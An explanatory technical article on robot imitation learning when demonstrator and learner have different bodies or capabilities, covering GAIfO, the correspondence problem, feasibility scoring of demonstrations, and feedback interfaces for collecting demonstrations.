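# Learning from demonstrators whose bodies or capabilities differ from the learner's

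## What demonstrations teach, and what changes when the bodies differ

Learning from demonstrations, or imitation learning, means training a machine by showing it how to do a task. A person steers a robot arm, or a camera films someone at work, and an algorithm turns the recordings into a controller. This is useful because nobody has to define success numerically, which is hard for tasks like folding a shirt. The agent in the recording is the demonstrator, and the agent that trains on the recording is the learner.

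The standard algorithms assume that the demonstrator and the learner have the same embodiment, meaning the body and controls that determine what an agent can do, but their embodiments often differ. A human hand differs from a two-fingered gripper, and a person using a joystick that drives one axis at a time cannot move a robot arm in all the ways its motors allow. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning from Observation* that even two robots of the same make come to differ when a battery runs down, a part develops a fault or the floor gets slippery.

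### A small grid

For example, a demonstrator on a five-by-five board starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right. It can move only up, down, left and right, so it needs eight moves, and it goes along the top row and then down the last column. The learner can also move diagonally, so it can cross in four. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of this in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, in which the best route takes the demonstrator 32 moves and the learner 24.

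The square an agent stands on is its state, and each move is an action. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$: the probability of landing in $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward is a number attached to a step, and the return adds the rewards up along the way:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

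Here $T$ is the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the reward is 1 for arriving at the goal and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the diagonal route has a return of $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ and the demonstrated route has a return of $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$. This is the highest return the demonstrator can get, because it can move in only four directions.

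### What each algorithm copies

Behavioural cloning treats the recording as a set of labelled examples, each pairing a state with the action the demonstrator took in it. The algorithm fits a policy that gives the recorded actions high probability, by minimising the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the pairs. The learner needs no practice of its own. On the grid, it learns to go right along the top row and down the last column, but it learns nothing about the other sixteen squares. One slip puts it on a square without data, where its next guess may take it further from the demonstrated path. Because cloning copies the demonstrator's action in each state, the learner doesn't use the diagonals.

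Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the demonstrator's purpose instead. It looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour beats the alternatives, then trains a policy on that reward by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error in pursuit of a high return. Many rewards can fit the same recording. For example, "reach the far corner" and "reach the far corner and keep to the edge" both explain the eight moves. Many policies can fit it too, and a common remedy, maximum entropy, is to choose the most random policy consistent with the data, because that choice adds the fewest assumptions. The learner copies a guess at the demonstrator's reward, and with a good guess it would take the diagonal. But if the alternatives include diagonal moves that were unavailable to the demonstrator, "arrive soon" no longer fits the demonstration, because a four-move route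 would score higher, and the search drifts toward rewards that favour the edge. Li and colleagues criticise the method because the inferred reward reflects the demonstrator's constraints in this way.

Adversarial imitation skips the separate guess. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the best-known version in 2016, under the name generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). A discriminator, which is a classifier, receives pairs of state and action and learns to tell the demonstrator's from the learner's. The policy trains by reinforcement learning with the discriminator's output as its reward, so that behaviour more like the demonstrator's earns more, and the two take turns improving. Burnwal and colleagues give the output of an ideal discriminator:

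$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\mu^E(s,a)}{\mu^E(s,a) + \mu^\pi(s,a)}$$

The two $\mu$ terms are the (discounted) frequencies with which the demonstrator and the learner take action $a$ in state $s$. Once the frequencies agree, $D^*$ is one half and the discriminator can do no better than chance. GAIL therefore trains the learner to match the demonstrator's whole distribution of states and actions. Unlike behavioural cloning, it has the learner practise in its own environment, where it can find out what happens after a mistake.

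The state-only version comes from Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, and usually goes by the initials GAIfO. It works from state-only demonstrations, sequences of states without the actions behind them, such as one might extract from a video. The discriminator receives a state and the state after it. Torabi and colleagues argue that the learner's actions should have the same effect on the environment as the demonstrator's, and need not be the same actions. Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, spell out the training. The discriminator gives every transition a number $D$ between 0 and 1. It trains to maximise the average of $\log D$ over the demonstrated transitions plus the average of $\log(1 - D)$ over the learner's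 own, which pushes $D$ toward 1 for the demonstrator's steps and toward 0 for the learner's. For each step the learner then receives the reward

$$r = -\log(1 - D)$$

(The 2018 paper has the two labels the other way round, which changes nothing of substance.)

GAIfO copies the distribution of transitions, which on the grid is enough to keep the learner on the long route. Suppose the learner already follows the demonstrated path exactly. Then $D$ is one half, each step earns $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and eight steps earn about 5.5 before discounting. A diagonal step never occurs in the demonstration, so an ideal discriminator gives it 0, and its reward is $-\log 1 = 0$. The four-move crossing therefore earns nothing. In the grid experiment of Li and colleagues, GAIfO and the other standard methods stayed on the demonstrated path and averaged more than 32 moves. The experiment used one fixed layout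 and a single demonstration, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often the problem occurs elsewhere.

### What counts as the same behaviour

Each of these algorithms assumes an answer to the question of when one body's behaviour matches another's. This question, called the correspondence problem, is older than any of the algorithms. *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning* (Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, 2002) gives the usual statement of it, covering animals, robots and software. If a person facing you raises her left arm, you could match her by raising your left arm or, as a mirror would, your right. If she carefully unwraps a container to get the chocolate inside and you tear yours open, you get the same result by a different action, which may or may not count as imitation. In one set of studies, dolphins responded to a trainer's raised legs by raising their tails, and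 the experimenters accepted that as a match.

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn define a correspondence as a pair of relations, one linking states of the two agents and one linking sequences of their actions. Corresponding actions, begun in corresponding states, must lead to corresponding states. The second relation links sequences because the learner may need several actions to match one of the demonstrator's. Usually many correspondences exist, so they add an error measure, sum it over a number of checkpoints, and have the learner look for the behaviour with the smallest total error. The measure can count actions, states, or both. The number of checkpoints sets what they call the granularity, and with a single checkpoint only the end result matters. They concede that the choice is a matter of judgement, and that different observers may judge the same attempt differently.

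In the grid example, the diagonal route is a poor imitation if there is a checkpoint after each of the eight moves, but a perfect one if the only checkpoint is at the end. Nothing in the recording shows which choice of checkpoints is right.

The question still arises with larger models. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), on general-purpose robot models, sorts methods by the cue they use to relate one body to another. Some use the stage the task has reached, others use the object's intended motion, and those closer to execution use the robot's body structure or contact signals. Each cue leaves part of the problem for the target robot to solve. For example, two grippers can aim for the same object motion, but one can still drop the object because its fingers have a different shape.

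### Learners that can do less, more, or both

*Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (Cao, Hao and colleagues, 2021) defines a transition from $s$ to $s'$ as feasible for the learner if some action of the learner produces it. If the dynamics are stochastic, the action only has to produce it with probability above zero. A demonstration is feasible if all its transitions are.

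Suppose the learner can do less than the demonstrator. Cao and colleagues picture an arm with seven joints that puts a book on a shelf, sometimes by reaching over the books already there and sometimes by going around them. A cheaper arm with three joints is to learn from the recordings. It can go over the books but not around them, and if it tries to follow the path around them it may run into the stack. On the grid, this is the case where the demonstrator has the diagonals and the learner doesn't. The very first demonstrated step is impossible, and an ideal GAIfO discriminator gives 0 to everything the learner does, a sensible staircase and aimless wandering alike. (Real discriminators are neural networks that blur neighbouring transitions together, so some signal survives, though not necessarily a helpful one.)

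Takebayashi and colleagues used simulations to measure how much demonstrations the learner cannot reproduce harm imitation. In one test, a point had to travel eight metres under a speed limit after training on twenty demonstrations along nearly the same path, ten within the limit and ten above it. Plain GAIfO reached the goal in 15% of trials. In another test, fifty demonstrations covered five paths, of which the point could follow two, and GAIfO succeeded in 50% of trials. The spread in the results is consistent only with each training run always succeeding or always failing, with three of twenty runs succeeding in the speed test and ten of twenty in the path test. The speed test was strict because a trial ended as soon as the policy broke the limit, whereas a real robot might only have lagged behind. Still, a variant of GAIfO that scores the feasibility of each transition and gives less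 weight to impossible ones did far better, which suggests that the impossible demonstrations caused the failures.

When the learner can do more than the demonstrator, every demonstration is feasible, so a feasibility check passes all of them, including some that are needlessly poor. Li and colleagues call such a demonstrator constrained, meaning competent but working through an interface, a body or a safety setting that allows fewer actions than the learner has. They distinguish this from the better-known problem of clumsy or inconsistent demonstrators, where the usual methods assume that the data contains some near-optimal behaviour and try to pick it out. A constrained demonstrator's data may contain none. For example, if the demonstrator could move in only four directions, the recordings will contain no diagonal moves, even if the learner can make them.

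The resulting fault is a copied limit, a feature of the learner's behaviour that is there only because the demonstrator could not do otherwise. Copied limits are harder to notice than the failures caused by impossible demonstrations, because the robot can still finish the task every time, though slowly. A robot that attempts a motion beyond its reach visibly fails when it falls over or hits the shelf.

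The two problems can also occur together. In *Imitation With ALICE*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2002) used chess pieces as stand-ins for bodies, with a queen wandering over the board and other pieces trying to imitate her. A bishop can make only some of the queen's moves, and because it can never leave its colour, it cannot copy her single step sideways. A knight has both problems, because it cannot slide as the queen does and she cannot jump as it does. Two knight's moves can add up to a slide of four squares along a row, but the knight lands off the row in between, so whether it has copied her again depends on where the checkpoints are. A robot learning from a person is probably more often in the knight's position than the bishop's. People can roll a pen between their fingers, which a two-fingered gripper cannot, and many robot arms can hold a pose far longer than a person comfortably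 can.

### Why the actions usually go

Most methods for mismatched bodies ignore the demonstrator's actions, even when they were recorded. The basic reason, according to Cao and colleagues, is that agents with different sets of actions cannot imitate each other's actions. Even the same command can have different effects on different bodies. Geiger, Hofmann and Schölkopf (2016), in *Experimental and causal view on information integration in autonomous agents*, imagine a self-driving car that leaves the road at a difficult spot. Other cars with the same hardware can learn to avoid the action it took there, but a car of another type cannot apply the lesson as directly.

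A related assumption is that the reward depends only on states or on transitions between them. Cao and colleagues adopt it because both agents do the same task in the same setting, and without something like it, inverse reinforcement learning across bodies would make little sense. *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms* (2020) describes inverse reinforcement learning as relying on the reward being a compact description of the task that other bodies can reuse. A different body can reuse the goal "arrive in the far corner" more easily than the instruction "press right four times". The assumption is a drawback when it matters how the agent acts, such as how much energy it uses or how hard a gripper squeezes, unless the designer includes those quantities in the state.

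Matching only how often the learner and the demonstrator visit each state is too loose. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of a demonstrator that circles clockwise and a learner that circles counterclockwise, who visit the same places equally often. Matching transitions from one state to the next distinguishes the two, but it also reimposes some of the demonstrator's limits. A learner that moves twice as fast covers twice the distance between recorded states, so it makes transitions that the demonstrator never made. Li and colleagues therefore reward progress toward the goal, whatever action achieved it.

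All of this assumes that the two agents' states are comparable, and Cao and colleagues assume a single shared state space. Joint angles don't meet that assumption when one arm has more joints than the other. Hudson, Warnell and colleagues (2021), in *Skeletal Feature Compensation for Imitation Learning with Embodiment Mismatch*, describe an earlier workaround in which a three-link arm learned from a two-link arm, using a discriminator that received only the position of the arm's tip. Someone had to choose the tip as the feature to match. Hudson and colleagues expect that choice to take more work, and the demonstrations to be less useful, as the bodies become more different.

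## Identifying the mismatch and collecting usable demonstrations

A remedy for one kind of mismatch can be useless against another. For example, a feasibility check does not screen out a demonstrator's slow detours if the learner can follow them. It therefore helps to find out how the two agents differ before choosing an algorithm and, if the demonstrations don't exist yet, before recording them.

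### What the two agents share

The two agents' states may take different forms, as when the demonstration is a film of a hand and the learner's states are joint angles. In *ImMimic*, Liu, Shin and colleagues (2025) estimate the positions of 21 joints in the filmed hand, then find the joint angles within the robot's limits that bring it closest to those positions. This step, called retargeting, gives the two agents a common state space, but someone still has to decide which points on the two bodies should correspond. Liu and colleagues tried two grippers and two robot hands, and found that a more human-looking hand didn't necessarily bring the robot's motion closer to the person's, because the arm and the mounting also affect the motion.

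The demonstrator may also see things that the learner cannot. *ARCap* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that robot cameras usually have a narrow field of view, so a person can do the task well while the robot's camera misses it. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a handheld gripper, UMI, that carries the same camera in the same position as the robot's own gripper.

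Starting states include the position of the robot's base. Chi and colleagues trained a policy to put an espresso cup on its saucer, and it succeeded in all 20 trials on one arm and 18 of 20 on another. In both failures, the second arm hit a joint limit. They think mounting the arm in a different position would have prevented this.

The demonstrator and learner may also differ in what they can do. Li and colleagues assume that in every state $s$ the demonstrator's actions are a subset of the learner's, $A_e(s) \subseteq A(s)$. An engineer can check this simply by replaying some recordings on the learner. If the learner cannot follow them, the assumption is false in at least one state. If it follows them easily, the engineer can try to program a faster route to the same goal. Success means that the learner has abilities the recordings don't use.

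### Where the demonstrator's limits come from

A demonstration can be slow or awkward for several reasons, and the recording alone is seldom enough to distinguish them. Finding the cause usually requires a small experiment that changes one thing and keeps the rest the same.

When the limit comes from the interface, the remedy is to change the controls. Chi and colleagues counted how many demonstrations they could collect in 15 minutes with a bare hand, with the UMI gripper, and with a 3D mouse steering a real arm. On the cup task, the gripper was more than three times as fast as the mouse and 48% as fast as the bare hand. The counts include time spent resetting objects and dealing with robot faults, so the motions account for only part of the gap. People could easily toss objects into bins with the gripper but could not do it with the mouse. The interface's limit is easier to see in demonstrations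 from a joystick that drives one axis at a time, because the path is made of separate straight segments.

An interface can also limit what the demonstrator feels. In *RUMI* (Avdiu, Bien and colleagues, 2026), operators packed a light bulb in simulation using a hand-held gripper as the controller. They squeezed the bulb with 5.7 newtons on average when the handle locked on contact, and with 18.5 when it didn't. The simulated bulb broke at 10 newtons, and the policy trained on the recordings made without the lock broke it in every trial. Removing the lock lowered the force on a heavy transformer block from 22.8 to 15.8 newtons, but the robot still packed the block in 99% of trials, so limited feedback can distort a recording without making the task fail.

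A limit that comes from the demonstrator's body remains when the controls change, and it affects practised demonstrators too. If everyone puts a heavy pan down halfway across the kitchen, with or without a tool, the cause is probably the human arm. A safety cap on speed makes recorded speeds cluster just below one value, often a round number, while the commanded speeds are higher. The cap is the easiest limit to confirm because someone set it and can look it up.

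Unskilled demonstrators vary from one attempt to the next and improve with practice, whereas constrained demonstrators repeat the same inefficiency every time. Liu and colleagues note that people who steer robots remotely often have to practise before their recordings are any good. Practice also teaches people to work around bad controls, which can make the two causes hard to tell apart, so it helps to look at the inefficiencies that remain once demonstrators have stopped improving.

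The remaining possibility is that the demonstrator has a false belief about how the machine responds. If so, seeing what the machine would do should change the person's behaviour, with the same controls and no extra training. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2025), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface*, saw something like this. They told four participants the robot's range and speed in advance and asked them to work as fast as those allowed. Throughout 50 demonstrations without feedback, the participants' motions stayed hard for the robot to reproduce. They improved when they could see a feasibility score after each attempt. The participants had already heard the limits and had the skill to respect them, so they lacked information, though they may have misjudged either the robot or their own speed.

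Demonstrators can also underestimate what the robot can do. Someone who wrongly thinks that an arm will tip over when extended will keep it folded. These motions are all feasible and the controls allow better ones, so only asking the person, or showing them the arm at full stretch, is likely to reveal the mistake.

### When the reward is not shared

Inverse reinforcement learning across bodies assumes that what was good for the demonstrator is good for the learner. To see when this fails, split the reward of agent $i$ into two parts:

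$$R_i(s,a,s') = G(s,s') - C_i(s,a,s')$$

Here $G$ is the value of progress on the task, which is the same for both agents, and $C_i$ is the effort, discomfort or risk that the step imposes on agent $i$'s body. The assumption is safe when $C_i$ is equal for both agents or too small to affect any choice.

Suppose a person has to carry a heavy crate up one floor. The stairs take 10 seconds and the ramp takes 25. If each second adds a penalty of 1, and strain adds 30 on the stairs and 5 on the ramp, the total penalty is 40 for the stairs and 30 for the ramp, so the person takes the ramp. A legged robot that can manage both without strain has penalties of only 10 and 25, so it should take the stairs. If the robot infers a reward from the person's choice and adopts it unchanged, it will learn to favour ramps. A feasibility check won't reveal this mismatch, because the robot can climb the ramp.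 Looking for options the person lacked won't reveal it either, because the person could have taken the stairs.

Rewarding speed would fix this example, but it would make others worse. A person may run through a puddle to save time, while a robot with unsealed motors should go around. The recording contains no evidence of that risk, because the demonstrator never faced it. Choices made for comfort are sometimes easier to handle. For example, a robot has no reason to copy someone who switches hands when one gets tired. But when a person keeps a hot pan away from their body to protect their skin, the robot still has reason to copy them, because the pan could burn people standing nearby.

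Demonstrators face burdens like these even in small laboratory tasks. Takahashi and colleagues asked participants to rate the workload of putting a pipette into a vial on a scale from 0 to 9.5. Physical demand got the highest rating, about 6.8 with or without feedback. The arm that learned from the participants' motions doesn't get tired, although the ratings don't show that tiredness changed those motions.

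A practical test is to ask the demonstrator about each feature of the demonstration, "Would you still do it this way if you had the robot's body?" If the answer is no, the designer should keep the goal and specify the learner's cost function separately. Inferring that function from behaviour is harder, because a demonstrator's limits and preferences can produce the same recording.

### Which methods suit which mismatch

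| What the checks find | Methods that suit it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| States come in different forms | Retargeting, or matching a shared feature such as the tip of the tool | The feature omits something the task needs |
| The learner can follow only some demonstrations | Feasibility scores that discard or give less weight to the rest, as Takebayashi and colleagues do | Some parts of the task end up with no data |
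| The learner can follow almost none | New recordings with feedback, or adapting the motions to the learner | The adapted motion no longer does the task |
| A competent demonstrator has fewer actions than the learner | Progress reward, as Li and colleagues propose | The learner drops a precaution that mattered |
| The demonstrator is unskilled or inconsistent | Ranking demonstrations by quality and learning what makes the better ones better | All the demonstrations share the same fault |
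| The demonstrator misjudges the machine | Showing what it can do and recording again, or inferring the belief together with the goal | The learner treats a mistake as a preference |
| Costs depend on the body | A shared reward for the task and separate costs for the learner | Nobody lists a cost that only the learner has |

Many projects will fit more than one row. Differences in the form of the states come first, because a feasibility score means little until the two agents' states are comparable. After that, false beliefs and bad controls are the easiest problems to correct, if the demonstrators are still available.

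### Showing demonstrators what the robot can do

ARCap, a system by Chen and colleagues, is for people who demonstrate with their own hands, without a robot present. The demonstrator wears motion-capture gloves and an augmented-reality headset, which draws a virtual robot over the real scene. The virtual robot follows the hand as far as its joints and speed limits allow. If the hand moves too fast, the robot falls behind and a frame in the display blinks yellow. If the robot would hit something, the frame flashes blue and a controller on the glove vibrates. The frame also marks what the robot's camera can see.

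Twenty people, half of them new to robot data collection, recorded demonstrations with ARCap, which gives feedback, and DexCap, an earlier system that doesn't. They demonstrated moving a tennis ball among obstacles for a four-fingered robot hand and assembling Lego blocks for a gripper. When Chen and colleagues replayed the recordings on real robots, ARCap's success rate was over 40% higher than DexCap's, and the rate at which the whole scene stayed in view was over 60% higher.

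They also trained policies on half an hour of ball recordings from each system. With recordings from first-time users, the robot succeeded in 60% of trials using ARCap data and in none using DexCap data. With the researchers' own recordings, it succeeded in 70% of trials using ARCap data and 25% using DexCap data. The paper's text gives this difference as 35%, but its results table shows 45 points. The smaller gap fits the idea that experts already know much of what beginners learn from the feedback, though the starting arrangements differed between the two comparisons. ARCap gives all its warnings at once, so the study can't show which of them helped.

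Avdiu and colleagues ran a smaller test in which five people used a hand-held gripper to make ten recordings each with a projected robot and ten without. Recordings that broke a joint limit fell from 16 of 50 without the projection to 3 of 50 with it, and those that broke a speed limit fell from 29 to 11. The projection came with a tool for lining up the starting pose, which may account for some of the difference. In *ARMADA*, Nechyporenko, Hoque and colleagues (2024) also found that live feedback from a virtual robot improved recordings, in a study with 15 people that replayed the motions on a real robot.

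Takahashi and colleagues estimate feasibility from the robot's own movements. In their 2025 study the robot first followed 2,500 random paths, which took about two and a half hours, and they trained two models on the result. Given two successive poses of the demonstrator's hand-mounted gripper, an inverse model predicts the command that would take the robot from one to the other. A forward model then predicts the pose $\hat p_{t+1}$ that this command would really produce. The score compares it with the demonstrated pose $p_{t+1}$:

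$$w_t = \exp\left(-\frac{|\hat p_{t+1} - p_{t+1}|}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

A perfect match scores 1. With their setting of $\sigma = 0.15$, an error of 0.045 lowers the score to about 0.37. After each demonstration, the person sees the path on a screen, coloured by score.

The four participants each gave 50 demonstrations with this picture as feedback and 50 without, and each resulting policy made 30 attempts to insert the pipette. On average, policies succeeded in 47% of attempts with neither feedback nor weighting by score, 63% with weighting alone, 85% with feedback alone and 93% with both. Results varied widely between participants. One participant's demonstrations produced 87% success without feedback or weighting, while another's success rate rose from 20% to 90%.

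The successor, by Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, adds vibration in the handle during the motion. Fifteen people first demonstrated without feedback, and then five used the picture, five the vibration and five both. The tasks were to move a peg past an obstacle into a vial, and to trace a circle for five laps. Policies succeeded at these rates:

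| Feedback | Peg insertion | Circle tracing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26.7% |
| Picture afterwards | 78% | 60% |
| Vibration during the motion | 66% | 80% |
| Both | 90% | 88% |

Vibration suited the circle task, where people usually erred by moving too fast and could slow down at once. But feasible demonstrations can still be hard to learn from. On the peg task, vibration produced the most feasible motions but worse policies than the picture did, probably because people's paths varied more.

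The round without feedback always came first, so some of the gain could be from practice. But practice alone is an unlikely explanation, because feasibility stayed low through 50 demonstrations without feedback in the 2025 study. The policies in the top row also trained without feasibility weighting, but this matters little here because the group with both kinds of feedback reached 88% on each task even without it. Weighting did matter when the policies trained on only the first half of that group's recordings, made while people were still adjusting. It raised success from 32% to 76% on the peg task and from 36% to 64% on the circle task.

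### Filtering recordings from hand-held grippers

The alternative is to let people move as they like and remove unsuitable recordings afterwards. UMI's software reconstructs the gripper's path from the camera's video and motion sensors. If the robot's base position and joint geometry are known, Chi and colleagues can check whether its arm could move the gripper along that path, and they keep only the recordings that pass. A recording that passes for one robot can therefore fail for a different robot, or for the same robot on a different table.

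A strict filter wastes a lot of work. *Spatial-UMI-Dream* (2026) gives the example of a cloth-folding demonstration that is discarded entirely because one frame violates the robot's limits. These losses add to those from recordings whose path the software can't recover. *Kinematic Interface for the Wild* (2026) relays a report that path reconstruction succeeds for less than 60% of original UMI recordings. The filter's losses may also not be random. If people tend to reach beyond the robot's limits when they fetch things from the back of a shelf, the filter removes most of the data about that area.

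*FeasibleCap* (2026) objects that checking demonstrations after collection gives the demonstrator no guidance during recording, so replays still fail and new recordings are still needed. Feedback during collection reduces this repeated work but puts a burden on someone else.

### What prevention costs

Following the vibration takes attention. In the 2026 study by Takahashi and colleagues, people who had only the vibration while tracing circles reported significantly more effort and frustration. The demonstrator can also lose steps without feeling any warning. By the published formula, the handle vibrates only when the score falls to 0.3 or lower, but training ignores every step below 0.7.

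A less obvious drawback of prevention is that it can create the opposite mismatch. Demonstrators who respect the robot's limits still have their own, so the recordings contain only what both bodies can do. On the circle task, people with feedback kept within the arm's speed limit, and in the test by Avdiu and colleagues, participants slowed down so that the projected robot could catch up. Some of that slowness is necessary for the intended robot, but a faster robot trained on the same recordings would copy a limit it doesn't have. Similarly, a slimmer robot would copy a wide detour that someone made to leave room for a bulky arm.

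Feedback that is too restrictive can hurt learning even for the intended robot. A model trained on a few hours of random motion may give a low score to a movement that the robot could make but that was not in the training data. The demonstrator then learns to avoid the movement, so the policy never gets an example of it.

Remote control goes furthest in preventing demonstrations the robot cannot perform, because the real robot carries out every motion as the person demonstrates it. However, nobody could demonstrate tossing with the 3D mouse.

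Filtering wastes some demonstrations, but it leaves the rest as people made them. A laboratory that keeps the original recordings can partly make up for the waste by filtering them again for a faster arm or a better mounting position. Live feedback changes how people move, so the faster motions they would have made without it are never recorded.

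## Scoring a demonstration by replaying it on the learner

One way to find out whether a learner can follow a demonstration is to have it try, usually in a simulator, and measure how far it strays from the recorded states. Engineers who know the geometry of a robot arm can instead check a recorded path against it without moving the arm, as Chi and colleagues do with recordings from the UMI gripper. But often nobody has a description of the robot, or the description leaves out something important, like how fast the motors can accelerate.

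### An early feasibility test

Price and Boutilier, in *Implicit Imitation in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (1999), had a learner practise on a grid by reinforcement learning while it observed a more experienced agent. The learner could see where the other agent went but not which actions it took. It had its own reward, which didn't have to match the demonstrator's, and it used the observations to estimate how much each square was worth. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the best return the learner can expect from there on. A learner normally works this out from its own actions, but Price and Boutilier added a term for the demonstrator's:

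$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max\left\{\max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'),\ \sum_{s'} P_D(s' \mid s)\,V(s')\right\}$$

Here $P$ is the learner's estimate of its own dynamics, and $P_D(s' \mid s)$ is how often the demonstrator moved to $s'$ when it was in $s$. The sum with $P_D$ is the value of doing whatever the demonstrator did. The learner doesn't know which of its own actions would do the same thing. If it has such an action, the extra term does no harm in the long run, and it is very useful early on because it helps the learner estimate the value of states it has hardly explored. In a maze whose solution took 133 steps, a learner with a demonstrator had reliable values after about 20,000 steps of practice, while one without needed around 150,000.

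The equation depends on the learner having every action the demonstrator has. Li and colleagues make the same assumption about constrained demonstrators. If the demonstrator can make a move the learner can't, the extra term can give a square a value the learner will never obtain, and the learner keeps going back to that square.

In *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning in Agents with Heterogeneous Actions* (2001), Price and Boutilier therefore have the learner test each demonstrated move before using it. For each of its own actions, the learner compares how often the demonstrator reached each next square with how often it estimates that action would lead there. It divides each difference by a measure of sampling error. If each of its actions differs significantly from the demonstrator's move for at least one next square, the learner treats the move as infeasible and drops the extra term there.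 Testing more next squares makes a false alarm more likely, so the test requires stronger evidence as their number grows.

Until the learner has enough samples, it assumes the move is feasible. If the assumption is wrong, the inflated value leads the learner to that square, where it collects the samples it needs to correct the mistake.

In one experiment, the demonstrator could move up, down, left and right on a ten-by-ten grid. The learners could move up, down and along one diagonal, so one step to the right took them two moves. A learner that used the test soon reached the goal as often as its actions allowed. A learner that imitated without the test never reached that rate, and in the long run it did worse than one that ignored the demonstrator.

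When a move fails the test, the learner loses the demonstrator's guidance at that square, even if it could get around the problem in a couple of moves. Price and Boutilier therefore added a search for a detour of up to $k$ moves that rejoins the demonstrated path. They tried this on a grid with a "river" three squares wide, with a penalty for every step in the water. With $k = 3$, the learner found a way across and went on to find the best solution, while a learner that had only the test gave up on crossing.

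This approach needs the learner to return to the same square many times. A robot arm with continuous joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state, so it can't count outcomes this way.

### Replaying the demonstration

Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, developed a score for robots like these. They use the usual definition, in which a transition from $s$ to $s'$ is feasible if some action $a$ of the learner gives $P(s' \mid s, a) > 0$. This is looser than Price and Boutilier's test, which compares whole distributions. For example, if the wind pushes a drone sideways once in a thousand flights, the sideways step counts as feasible, although the drone can't make it at will. The two criteria agree when each action has only one possible outcome.

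The definition is hard to apply directly because the learner's dynamics are usually unknown. Even with a simulator that gives the next state for any action, one would have to search a huge range of actions at every step. Cao and Sadigh instead have the learner move randomly in a simulator and use those movements to train an inverse dynamics model $f$, like the one Takahashi and colleagues use to give people feedback.

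They then replay each demonstration. The learner begins in the demonstration's starting state $s_0$. If $s_t$ is the demonstrated state at step $t$ and $\hat s_t$ is the learner's, the replay follows the rule

$$\hat s_0 = s_0, \qquad a_t = f(\hat s_{t-1}, s_t), \qquad \hat s_t \sim P(\cdot \mid \hat s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

At each step, the model receives the learner's current state and the demonstration's next state, and the learner takes the action the model outputs. Because each action depends on the learner's actual state, the learner can sometimes make up for an error on the next step.

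Cao and Sadigh average the distance between $\hat s_t$ and $s_t$ over the trajectory. If this average is $F$, the feasibility score is

$$w_f = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F < d_{\min} \\ 1 - \dfrac{F - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}} & \text{if } d_{\min} \le F \le d_{\max} \\ 0 & \text{if } F > d_{\max} \end{cases}$$

The lower threshold, $d_{\min}$, makes some allowance for errors in the model. Beyond $d_{\max}$, the demonstration counts for nothing.

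Cao and Sadigh prefer a graded score because a yes-or-no answer treats a demonstration the learner can nearly follow the same as one it can't come close to following. An arm that has to pass a centimetre to one side of the recorded path can probably still learn from the demonstration. A yes-or-no test would also be hard to use with a learned model, because the model's small errors would make almost every demonstration fail.

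### A learner with a speed limit

Suppose the learner moves along a straight line and covers at most 1 metre per step. The thresholds are $d_{\min} = 0.25$ and $d_{\max} = 2.25$ metres, and each demonstration has four steps. Suppose also that the inverse model is perfect, so the learner goes at full speed whenever it is behind.

| Demonstrated speed (metres per step) | Distance behind after each step (metres) | Average distance | Feasibility score |
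|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 0 |

The score depends on a demonstration's length as well as how far it exceeds the limit. If the demonstration at 1.5 metres per step lasted eight steps instead of four, the average distance would be 2.25 and the score would fall from 0.5 to 0, even though each step would be no harder.

The score also depends on when an impossible step comes. Suppose a demonstration moves 1 metre per step except for one 2-metre leap. If the leap comes at the start, the learner stays 1 metre behind throughout and the score is 0.625. If it comes on the last step, the average distance is only 0.25 and the score is 1. But a late mistake can ruin the task, as when a gripper can't quite reach the shelf.

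The replay also doesn't distinguish between a path the learner can't follow and one it can only follow more slowly. The learner in the example could cover the same 6 metres in six steps instead of four. Cao and Sadigh say that any measure of distance between sequences would work as $F$, so $F$ could be one that ignores timing, if the learner also gets extra steps to finish.

### Errors in the model and the thresholds

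Real inverse models make mistakes, and these affect the score in the same way as the learner's own limits. Suppose the random movements used for training never went faster than 0.5 metres per step, so the model never commands more than that. When the learner replays the demonstration, which moves at 0.8 metres per step, it falls another 0.3 metres behind on every step. The average distance and the score are both 0.75, although the learner could have followed the demonstration exactly.

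Cao and Sadigh want the model to output the closest available action when a step is impossible for the learner, but all its training examples are steps the learner really made. Its output for an impossible step is therefore an extrapolation, which may be good when the step is only slightly too long, but there is less reason to trust it when the step goes through a wall.

Errors can also build up over a replay, because each step begins where the last one ended. Once the learner is far behind, the model has to connect states that are further apart than any pair in its training data. Cao and Sadigh try to allow for this when they set the thresholds. They replay the learner's own random trajectories, which are feasible by construction, and set $d_{\min}$ to the smallest average distance among them. This is strict, because every random trajectory then scores below 1 except the best-replayed one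 and any that tie with it.

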